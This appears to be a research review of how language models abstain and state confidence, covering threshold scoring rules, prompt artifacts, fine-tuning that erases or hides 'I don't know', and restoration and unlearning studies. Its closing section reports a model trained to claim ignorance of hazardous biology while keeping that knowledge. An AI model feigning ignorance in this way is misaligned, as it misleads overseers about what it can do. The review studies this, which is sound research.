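Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a scoring rule to the questions in existing benchmarks. The rule deducts 1 point for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9 (their preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2). An evaluator can then compare a model's accuracy and error rate across thresholds without asking the model to state its confidence.

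In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention instead of penalizing wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version, so the best policy is the same.

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was the more accurate of the two when the prompt stated how answers would be scored. Evidently, GPT-5-mini had abstained on some questions because it hadn't been given the scoring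 rule.

They also tested four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, as they should if the rule sets a task, but they didn't abstain enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### One added line and the size of the penalty

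*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the rule on smaller open models. The main set had 12 checkpoints from four open recipes (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B). Each recipe supplied one checkpoint after SFT, one after preference optimisation and the final release. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA. In the plain version of the rule, Moon told the model that it should abstain if its probability of being correct was below *t* and that abstaining would count as *t* correct. A second version added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

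The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. Phi-4 and Mistral-7B come from a smaller exploratory test.

| Model | Plain, no rule | Plain, 0.5 | Plain, 0.75 | Plain, 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, 0.5 | Line, 0.75 | Line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, final | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2, final | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
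| Tulu 3, final | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| SmolLM3, final | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Mean of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Phi-4 | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 30 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 without it, even though the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 9.

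A ceiling could explain the first of these results, since a model that already declines 93 per cent of questions can't decline many more, but it can't explain the second, because abstention had plenty of room to rise under the plain rule. Abstention also rose little, by at most 3.4 points, in the four exploratory models that declined only 38 to 66 per cent of questions with the line.

Changing the wording at the same threshold also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. Stating the rule as point penalties gave 24 per cent abstention, and two paraphrases gave 35 and 10 per cent. The "I abstain" line both names a way to decline and keeps the reply short, so Moon tested the two separately. Adding a request for a short reply to the rule lowered abstention to 9 per cent. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55 per cent. Most of the line's effect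 therefore seems to come from offering a way to decline, as one would expect if abstaining is a habit tied to a format.

Individual decisions show the same pattern under the plain rule. A model whose estimates stay fixed should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. On average, models did this on 13.5 per cent of questions, and the final OLMo 3 model did it on 40 per cent. Moon allows that the stated threshold might change a model's estimates, or that some decisions might just be noisy.

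With the line, such reversals were rare. The rule requires flat abstention from a model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Such low estimates wouldn't be absurd for the final OLMo 3 model, which declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5 and would have got only 32 per cent of those right. Calling its behaviour a failure would require showing that the model had better estimates available or couldn't apply the rule to the ones it had.

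### When the prompt supplies the probability

Moon tested the second possibility by giving the models the probability. Each prompt showed a question and the model's own answer, stated that the answer had a *c* per cent chance of being correct, gave the rule, and asked the model to either give the answer or abstain. The model should then only need to compare two numbers, without having to judge how likely it was to be right.

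Let *G*(*c*, *t*) be the probability of choosing to give the answer. The score for responsiveness is

$$E = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in \{60,70,80,85\}} \bigl[G(c,0.5) - G(c,0.9)\bigr] \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in \{20,40,95\}} \bigl[G(c,0.5) - G(c,0.9)\bigr]$$

In the first group, the rule requires the model to answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. In the second group, it requires the same choice at both thresholds, so subtracting that group's result from the first's removes any general shift in willingness to answer. The score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

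The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, since a model that switched from abstaining to answering at the right thresholds, but did so gradually, could score 0.22, or only 0.05 if its response were half as steep. But the checkpoints also switched at the wrong points. The final OLMo 3 model became more likely to answer than to abstain at a stated probability of 55 per cent when the threshold was 0.5, and at 68 per cent when it was 0.9. In Tulu 3, the switching point fell as the threshold rose.

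Part of the reason may be that some models didn't rely only on the probability they were given. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own assessment of the answer mattered about as much as the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its low score is better evidence of a failure to apply the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average score rose to 0.18, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51.

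Larger models were better at the comparison, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they answered real questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. Being able to apply a threshold to a supplied number was evidently not enough for them to apply one to their own uncertainty.

### Which questions the models decline

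A prompt that triggers a habit might make a model decline questions at random, or the model might still choose which ones to decline using its existing sense of what it knows. To find out which, Moon used P(True), a measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced. In a new conversation, the model sees its best guess and chooses between "true" and "false". P(True) is the probability it assigns to "true". Moon compared the questions each model had declined with the same number of questions that had the lowest P(True).

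Under the plain rule, the questions the models declined included about 7 more correct guesses per 100 abstentions than the ones they would have declined based on P(True). This suggests that the models weren't using all the information available to them about their own answers, but the result is fragile. The difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across checkpoints, and it shrank to about 1 when Moon kept only questions whose answer hadn't changed between prompts. Another measure, based on asking the model before it answered whether it knew the answer, was no better for choosing which questions to decline than the models' own choices.

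It's also unclear how many of the abstentions under the plain rule were decisions to abstain. More than a third were replies that didn't begin by declining but that another model judged to contain no real attempt to answer. With the "I abstain" line, nearly all abstentions were explicit, so the evidence is clearer. The models answered 7 to 9 per cent of questions, and their best guesses on those were right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent over all questions. Choosing the same number of questions by P(True) gave 87 to 89 per cent accuracy, a difference well within the margin of error.

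The line in the prompt made the models decline far more questions, and the few they still answered were mostly ones they could answer correctly. This fits the repurposing account, on which a changed prompt should shift how readily a model abstains more than which questions it abstains on. The model seems to abstain when some signal of knowledge falls below a threshold, though only an intervention inside the network could show that the signal causes the decision.

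Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. This method used labelled answers to convert P(True) into a probability of being right, and gave the model's best guess whenever that probability exceeded *t*. It answered 46 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. At 0.5, its answers were right 71 per cent of the time, and it outscored the "I abstain" line in all 12 checkpoints, so the models had information that would have justified answering many more questions at that threshold.

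The advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9, and it depended on having labels for similar questions. With labels from TriviaQA only, the method answered too many PopQA questions at 0.75 and did worse than the line. P(True) thus ranks answers usefully, but its scale has to be corrected for each kind of question, a problem it shares with temperature scaling.

### The same prompts at different stages

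Moon's checkpoints come from successive stages of the same recipes, so they also show what preference optimisation changed while the prompts stayed the same. On 500 multiple-choice questions, Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. Overconfidence was 0.093 higher after preference optimisation than after SFT (95 per cent confidence interval 0.084 to 0.101), and it rose in all four recipes while accuracy barely changed. The recipes aren't independent, since three of them use much the same preference data.

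Fitting a separate temperature to each checkpoint removed nearly all of the increase in calibration error. For OLMo 3, the best temperature was 2.19 after SFT and 3.57 after preference optimisation. With these adjustments, the two stages differed by at most 0.015 in calibration error and 0.016 in AUROC in every recipe. Preference optimisation had made the probabilities more extreme but left their ranking almost unchanged.

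Scores under the plain threshold rule improved over the same step, again in all four recipes. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the average score per question rose from −0.79 to −0.28, largely because the model abstained more. Token probabilities are therefore a poor guide to when a model will answer, since they can become more overconfident while the model becomes more cautious about answering.

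The models already responded to the "I abstain" line after SFT. At a threshold of 0.75, the SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 explicitly declined 92 to 97 per cent of questions. It is hard to tell from these models whether the habit began before SFT. Moon tested a SmolLM3 checkpoint from before SFT, and it scored above zero under the rule, but mostly because it kept writing until it reached the output limit and the grader counted many of those replies as abstentions.

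### A third option called "Unknown"

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, studied a similar effect in logic problems, where it is easier to say what the right answer is. They gave three commercial models 1,000 problems, each with a conclusion that the premises showed to be true or false. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third answer, the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. (The models ran on a partner company's own servers and, according to Ling and colleagues, performed very differently from the public versions, so these figures may not apply to the products of the same name.)

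Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" and argue that adding an extra option causes it, regardless of the option's wording. In one test, they replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose the meaningless word almost as often, with differences of at most 6.2 points. One response explicitly used "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The test shows that the word "Unknown" isn't necessary for abstention, but the conclusion that meaning plays no part goes too far. The prompt still included the question of whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined", so the models could infer what the third option meant, and one model's response about a placeholder suggests that it did. A fairer test would also remove "undetermined" from the question.

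Some of the effect probably comes from a change of task. A model with two options can pick whichever seems more likely, but adding "Unknown" means it must also judge whether the premises settle the matter, and it may miss a long proof. Abstention increased with the number of steps in the proof, though it could exceed 20 per cent even on problems with one to three steps. When "Unknown" was the correct answer, the models chose it 85.1 per cent of the time. Together with the 65.5 per cent of answerable problems they attempted, this gives a separation *d* of 1.4 on the measure used earlier for abstention training. The models overused "Unknown", but they still chose it much more often when it was correct than when it was not.

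To see whether the models could have solved the problems they declined, Ling and colleagues asked again without the third option. Accuracy on these problems was between 52.5 and 83.4 per cent, depending on the model and the set of problems, and 66 per cent overall, where guessing would give 50. They reason that if a model either knows the answer or guesses, an accuracy of 66 per cent means that it knew about 32 per cent of the answers:

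$$0.66 = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = 0.32$$

They call this a lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't reflect ignorance. But a model that is 66 per cent sure of every answer would get the same score without knowing any of them for certain, and it might then be reasonable to decline. Besides removing an option, the second prompt followed the model's first attempt, urged it to take care, and told it that reasoning could settle the question. Some of the recovered answers may come from the extra attempt and the encouragement, so the result doesn't show that the prompt uncovered answers the model already had.

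Ling and colleagues also claim that the middle layers preserve the correct answer and that later layers override it. Their evidence is indirect. They converted the internal state at each layer of three OLMo 3 7B models into token probabilities, and found that adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the middle layers contained the correct "true" or "false". A separate classifier, applied to the models' written reasoning on declined problems, detected the correct conclusion in 40.6 per cent of cases and the opposite one in 37.4 per cent, which is no better than chance.

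Adding "Unknown" as an option raised its log-probability, relative to the other two answers, by 11.7 in the SFT version of OLMo 3, by 5.4 in the base model, and by only 0.6 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. Instruction tuning increased the use of "Unknown" in the two smaller of four Gemma 4 models. In the two larger ones, the base and tuned versions used it at nearly the same rate, partly because the larger base models chose it more often than the smaller ones did. Instruction tuning can therefore strengthen the response to an extra option, but base models already show that response.

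### The same answer in a different turn

A prompt can also change how confident a model is in an answer it is given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* put identical answers either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, or in the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence in them. It tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, using all four options for each question.

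The tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Average confidence rose by 0.16 when measured by P(True), by 0.18 when the model gave a percentage and by 0.27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the increases were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. Sycophancy would have made the models more confident in the user's answer.

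The paper suggests that a model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it had reason to give that answer. This would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but at least three of the four answers to each question were planted. The comparison also isn't perfectly clean, because some prompts used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

The weights are the same in both conditions, so the tuned models can still produce the more moderate assessment, but putting the answer in the assistant's turn hides it. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the model expressed its confidence, and sometimes brought it below the base model's. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that a prompt can uncover an assessment that is otherwise hidden. That assessment may not be the base model's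 own estimate, though, because a tuned model could be less confident about a user's answer for unrelated reasons.

The chat format accounts for less of the overconfidence in token probabilities. The average ECE on MMLU was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models with the base model's plain prompt, and 0.220 for the tuned models in chat format. Removing the chat format therefore eliminated only about a sixth of the increase. Huang and colleagues' plain prompt had a much larger effect, but it also contained worked examples, which may have taught the models how to answer.

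### Training a model to follow the threshold

If models don't apply a stated threshold by default, training might teach them to. Moon tested this by adding a small set of weights to the final OLMo 3 model and training them on about 2,300 TriviaQA questions. Moon trained the model to answer whenever the prompt stated no threshold. When the prompt stated a threshold *t*, either 0.5 or 0.9, the model was trained to answer only if its corrected P(True) exceeded *t*.

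The model learned something about the trained thresholds but didn't learn the rule. It answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9, but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered more than at 0.5. A second version, trained on four thresholds and more examples, did better. It answered 64 per cent at 0.3, 54 per cent at 0.4 and 27 per cent at 0.5, with the share continuing to fall at higher thresholds, and it almost never reversed a decision in the wrong direction. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, because at the thresholds left out of training its decisions matched the intended rule no better than the rule at a neighbouring threshold.

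Both versions depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered.

| Prompt | Before training | Two thresholds | Four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording, threshold 0.5 | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| Trained wording, threshold 0.75 | 38% | 1% | 5% |
| The same, after "Keep your reply to a few words." | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| Paraphrase of the 0.75 rule | 93% | 37% | – |
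| Wrong answers cost 1 point (threshold 0.5) | 40% | 36% | 39% |
| Wrong answers cost 3 points (threshold 0.75) | 42% | 36% | 40% |
| Wrong answers cost 4 points (threshold 0.8) | 46% | 39% | 43% |

Adding one harmless sentence to the start of the prompt raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1 per cent to 94 per cent, close to the model's rate before training. With point penalties, it also behaved almost as it had before training, including answering slightly more often as the penalty grew. Comparison with the starting model, a control that most studies of prompts lack, shows that the old disposition was still there and that the new one applied mainly to prompts like those in training. The new behaviour did persist when the prompt was paraphrased, so it wasn't tied to the exact words.

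The model may not have been using its own uncertainty to decide what to decline, either. Moon trained another copy of OLMo 3 to follow a different model's P(True), and that copy chose which questions to decline just as well. It had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. Qwen2.5-7B, however, scored above zero at a threshold of 0.75, which was absent from its training, and it chose slightly better when trained on its own P(True) than on another model's. This was a single training run on one model, but it means OLMo 3's failure doesn't establish a limit on what such training can do.

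Training the stated confidence instead of the decision also worked better on Qwen than on OLMo 3. After training, two of the three OLMo 3 versions gave a confidence of 29 per cent for almost every answer, while the Qwen version used 14 different values. Applying an external threshold to Qwen's values produced a positive score at 0.75.

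## What further fine-tuning removes and what it restores

Moon trained a released assistant in order to change when it abstains. Most people who fine-tune an assistant have another aim, such as teaching it a company's records, and may unintentionally remove its readiness to say "I don't know". Two studies examined this loss and disagree about what remains inside the network. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model could still detect the limits of its knowledge but had stopped expressing them. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal distinction between known and unknown had disappeared too.

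Both teams call their starting model "base", but both started with an assistant model that had already been post-trained. Their experiments therefore show how further training changes the effects of earlier post-training, but they don't test whether post-training hides the calibrated uncertainty of a true base model.

### Sixty updates of honesty training

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that take more than one step to answer. They measured what they call honesty by how well the model declined the unanswerable questions in FalseQA, which rest on a false premise. Honesty fell substantially during the fine-tune, then rebounded sharply within 60 updates when they trained the model further on examples made with the R-Tuning recipe.

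Shi and colleagues also trained probes to separate FalseQA's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model worked well at every layer. Probes trained on the starting model also worked on the fine-tuned one, so the features they used had survived largely unchanged. But a false premise is visible in a question's wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the question is odd. A model can represent that oddness without estimating whether it can answer correctly.

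### Putting old weights back

If fine-tuning damages only the expression of uncertainty, a small repair should be enough. Shi and colleagues' method, honesty-critical neurons restoration (HCNR), returns some of the weights to their values before the fine-tune. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix. They measure its importance *s* by the average squared gradient of the loss, once on 128 honesty examples and once on 128 examples of the new task, and rank the neurons by

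$$r = s_{\text{honesty}}\,\log\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

The score is high for neurons that matter a lot for honesty and less for the task. HCNR selects the top-scoring half of the neurons in each layer but restores them only in the 40 per cent of layers where fine-tuning moved them most, or about 20 per cent of the weights. Because fine-tuning also changed the other weights, a last step adjusts the restored ones to bring each layer's output on the honesty examples closer to the starting model's.

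According to the paper's abstract, HCNR recovers 33.25 per cent of the lost honesty. The main text doesn't define this figure, and the results tables omit the starting model, so they don't show how much honesty was lost. The figure may be a relative gain in F1, the paper's main score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in declining unanswerable questions. Averaged over five question sets, HCNR raised F1 from 52.0 to 72.8 after the HotpotQA fine-tune, and from 57.2 to 73.0 after a similar fine-tune on medical exam questions. Those are gains of 40 and 28 per cent, or 34 per cent on average. If the figure instead means the share of the loss that HCNR recovered, about two-thirds of the loss remained.

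F1 is also a generous measure, because a model that declines everything scores 66.7 when half the questions are unanswerable. On FalseQA, HCNR raised F1 from 56.5 to 68.3, yet the gap between the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions that the model declined shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 percentage points. If *u* and *a* are those two shares and the set contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, then

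$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{1+u+a}$$

This and the gap, *u* − *a*, determine both shares. The table gives the results for three of the question sets. NEC contains questions about concepts that don't exist, and RefuNQ contains questions designed to induce refusal.

| Share of questions declined | FalseQA, unanswerable | FalseQA, answerable | NEC, unanswerable | NEC, answerable | RefuNQ, unanswerable | RefuNQ, answerable |
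|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After HotpotQA fine-tune | 50% | 26% | 24% | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| After honesty training as well | 86% | 65% | 98% | 89% | 83% | 51% |
| After HCNR instead | 89% | 71% | 82% | 46% | 79% | 41% |

Both repairs made the model decline far more questions of every kind. HCNR barely changed *d*, the measure of separation used earlier for abstention training, on FalseQA (0.6 to 0.7) or RefuNQ (1.1 to 1.0). Only NEC improved clearly, from 0.6 to 1.0. So the repairs mostly restored a tendency to decline, and the repaired models declined many questions that had answers. This partly supports Shi and colleagues, since on two of the three sets the fine-tuned model already separated the questions about as well as the repaired one. It also makes the rebound within 60 updates less impressive, because a model can learn to decline more often without using any information about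 its own limits.

The choice of neurons mattered less than HCNR's name suggests. When Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons and kept the final adjustment, average F1 after the HotpotQA fine-tune was 65.4, a score that kept about two-thirds of the full method's gain. HCNR's success also doesn't show that the fine-tuned model had kept its self-knowledge, because the method copies weights from the starting model and then matches that model's outputs. It could work even if the fine-tune had erased what it restores, as could blending an assistant's weights with those of its base model.

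### New facts and confident inventions

Shen and colleagues taught assistants facts they could not already have known. The PISTOL dataset has 20 questions about each of 20 invented contracts. Another dataset, TOFU, covers 200 invented authors, and a third contains news from the first half of 2025, after the models' training data ended. The researchers then asked the assistants 187 questions about other things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. Human judges counted a response as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to what the question was about.

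The starting models had abstained appropriately on such questions, but they never did after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. For example, when asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original Llama3-8B-Instruct replied that it was not aware of any such announcement. A version fine-tuned only on the invented contracts answered that it was the death of a 14-year-old boy.

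The table gives abstention rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Experience replay mixes examples of abstention into the training data.

| Method | After PISTOL | After TOFU | After recent news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% | 2% | 0% |
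| Experience replay | 81% | 49% | 65% |
| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% |

R-Tuning's near-zero scores may partly reflect the strict definition, because the method adds an expression of uncertainty after an answer and the judges rejected hedged answers.

SEAT, short for sparse entity-aware tuning, has two parts. It freezes a random 80 per cent of the weights, which limits how far the network can drift. It also copies each training question, replaces the name in it with an invented one, and penalises the model for responding differently from the starting model. If *x̃* is an altered question, the loss is

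$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and γ is 1. The penalty is meant to stop the model from treating a stranger's contract as one it has learned. SEAT's models still reproduced the new facts almost perfectly. They also answered 99 per cent of common factual questions correctly, so they weren't simply declining everything.

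As Shen and colleagues say, SEAT doesn't require users to supply alignment data, but its penalty in effect trains the new model to copy the starting model's abstentions, because the starting model abstains on most questions about invented names. The sparse half of the method is more informative about depth. With 80 per cent of the weights frozen and no penalty, the model learned the contracts and still abstained on 81 per cent of the unverifiable questions. A model can therefore learn new facts without losing the habit of abstaining, which unrestricted fine-tuning removes as a side effect.

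Shen and colleagues plotted the final layer's state at the last token of each question, using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most. In the starting model, questions about familiar facts and questions about invented ones formed separate groups. After fine-tuning on PISTOL, questions about TOFU's invented authors, which the model had never seen, mixed with those about familiar facts and the newly learned contracts. Fine-tuning with SEAT kept the unfamiliar questions separate.

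### Why the two studies disagree

The training datasets differ in how much of their content a model already knows, which should matter. HotpotQA's answers come from Wikipedia, so a model will already know some of them. In PISTOL and TOFU, every example pairs an unfamiliar name with a confident answer, so the model may learn to answer whatever it is asked. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared versions of a model fine-tuned on different proportions of claims the model already knew. The version trained only on known claims had the highest F1 on FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ. Those trained on more unknown claims declined less reliably and less selectively.

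The behavioural results fit this too. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, Shi and colleagues' model still declined to answer roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the unanswerable questions in the three sets above, whereas Shen and colleagues' models stopped abstaining altogether. The two teams may therefore have studied models with different amounts of damage.

The studies also tested different abilities. A false premise contradicts something the model has learned, so the model needs only its earlier knowledge to detect it. An invented author contradicts nothing the model has learned, so the model has to detect that it has no information about the name. Training on hundreds of invented names could plausibly destroy this ability while leaving the detection of false premises intact. Shi and colleagues did test behaviour on non-existent concepts, but their probe results are for FalseQA.

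A probe is trained to find any direction in the representation that separates two groups, while a plot of principal components shows only the directions with the most variation. Shen and colleagues computed their components from the unverifiable questions alone, so the components may not include the direction that best separates known from unknown. A probe could still easily separate groups that overlap in such a plot.

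The final layer at the last token is also an awkward place to look for hidden knowledge, because the network computes the first word of its reply from that state. If the reply now begins with an invented address instead of an apology, the state must have changed. Shen and colleagues prove that a large fall in abstention requires a large movement of these final states, so the movement they plotted mostly restates the change in behaviour. A probe on the middle layers after PISTOL would better test whether the distinction had gone, as would Shi and colleagues' transfer test with invented names in place of false premises.

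Differences in the amount of training may also explain why the results conflict. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the other half. But when a dropped form appeared in the context, they still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more steps. A model that had learned two languages and was then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

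The two processes depend differently on the learning rate η, the size of each update. A consistent push moves the weights a distance proportional to η*t* in *t* steps, while random noise moves them by about η√*t*. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{behaviour}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^{2}}$$

This matches what Luo and colleagues measured. Halving the learning rate doubled the time to suppress the behaviour and quadrupled the time to lose the representation. On this account, Shi and colleagues stopped after the fast process of suppression, while Shen and colleagues continued into the slower loss of the representation. This is probably not the main explanation, because PISTOL has only 400 questions and the slow process would have needed a great many passes over them.

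Evidence also suggests that learning new facts can damage more than a model's ability to express uncertainty. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and compared the probability of "yes" with whether they then did. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on trivia answers, the AUROC of this judgement on unseen questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519, close to chance. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of a model's answers, scored only 0.526 after the fine-tune. If the model had only stopped reporting its uncertainty, that spread should still have reflected some of it.

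Accuracy on the unseen questions also fell, from 67 to 55 per cent, so what the model could answer had changed, as well as its judgement of what it could answer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the false answers that follow training on unknown facts to the model forgetting facts it used to know. Such a model's judgement may still be accurate for what it knew before the training, but not for what it knows now.

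### What fast relearning shows

Shi and colleagues found a rebound within 60 updates but lacked a needed control. They could have taken an assistant whose post-training had never taught it to abstain and given it the same HotpotQA fine-tune, then the same honesty training. The control in the earlier story-writing experiment learned so quickly that a rebound within 60 updates may show only that abstention is easy to learn.

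Fu and colleagues' results nearly provide one. They trained seven models on new facts, then trained them to judge whether they could answer a question. They also trained copies that hadn't been taught the new facts to make the same judgement. The table shows the AUROC of these judgements.

| Model | At the start | After new facts | After new facts, then judgement training | After judgement training only |
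|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 | 0.717 |

Taken alone, the 3B model looks like a case of restoration. New facts reduced its judgement almost to chance, and the later training brought it back above where it began. But the two smallest models had been near chance from the start, and the same training raised them to 0.73 and 0.78. A good score after retraining therefore doesn't show that an ability had been there before. (Fu and colleagues compare end points and not speeds, and the small models might have had a usable signal that they couldn't put into a yes or no, so the control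 isn't perfect.)

In studies with proper controls, earlier learning usually leaves a trace, though often a small one. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained a speech model first on German and then on another language, to imitate a child adopted abroad. The model later relearned German in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models never trained on it needed to learn it. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters replaced the model's earliest layers, which showed roughly where the trace was. In Zhou's experiment with invented facts, the advantage was largest in the first relearning steps and faded as all the models approached ceiling performance. Zhou also trained the model on wrong answers to some of the questions, and this gave it no head start on the right ones, which rules out mere familiarity with the questions as the cause.

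Fast recovery can also mislead when the model does badly on other material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) showed models five examples of material they had been made to forget by various methods. Under two of the methods, the models recovered sooner than models retrained from scratch without that material. Under a third, they recovered within four or five passes but scored zero on everything they were supposed to have kept. After some of the honesty training in Shi and colleagues' study, the model regained abstention on unanswerable questions but lost many of its answers to answerable ones, a milder form of the same problem.

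*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that could serve as a control without repeating a company's post-training. The method trains a randomly initialized network to imitate the outputs of a model that has supposedly forgotten something. The copy behaves the same way but relearns the forgotten skill much more slowly, so the original's speed must have come from something not visible in its outputs. One could copy Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned model the same way and give both versions the 60 updates. For the comparison to be fair, the copy would have to be good enough at everything else, which takes a lot of compute with 8 billion parameters.

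### "I don't know" as a mask

A model trained to abstain can still have the knowledge it declines to give, the reverse of a confident model that may keep a hidden ability to abstain. Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, usually because it is dangerous or private. One simple method teaches the model to decline questions about that knowledge. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge of hazardous biology was gone by asking about it in multiple-choice form, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

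An 8-billion-parameter model (the paper calls it Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another) scored 71.1 per cent before this training and 70.7 per cent after it, so the training left its knowledge intact. The training also did little to hide that knowledge, since the model declined only 15 per cent of open questions on the subject, up from 6 per cent. When Gu and colleagues then asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, it maintained its refusal in 35 per cent of those cases.

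This is a clear example of a model learning new behaviour while keeping its old knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about honest abstention than the phrase "I don't know" suggests. The sample responses in the training data are safety refusals, since they decline to discuss biological weapons. A model that has learned to say it can't discuss a subject doesn't contradict itself by later denying that it is ignorant of it, but the follow-up test counts that "No" as a failure of consistency.

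Gu and colleagues also tried to make the model's abstentions match its remaining knowledge. They first used an existing method to scramble its internal representations of the hazardous material, which lowered its multiple-choice accuracy to near chance. Then they trained the states in a middle layer towards a "refusal direction", an average taken from 20 unanswerable questions. The resulting Zephyr-7B model declined 61 per cent of the questions and maintained three-quarters of those refusals when asked again. When the questions were repeated in a longer test, the share it declined fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 25 per cent in the fifth.

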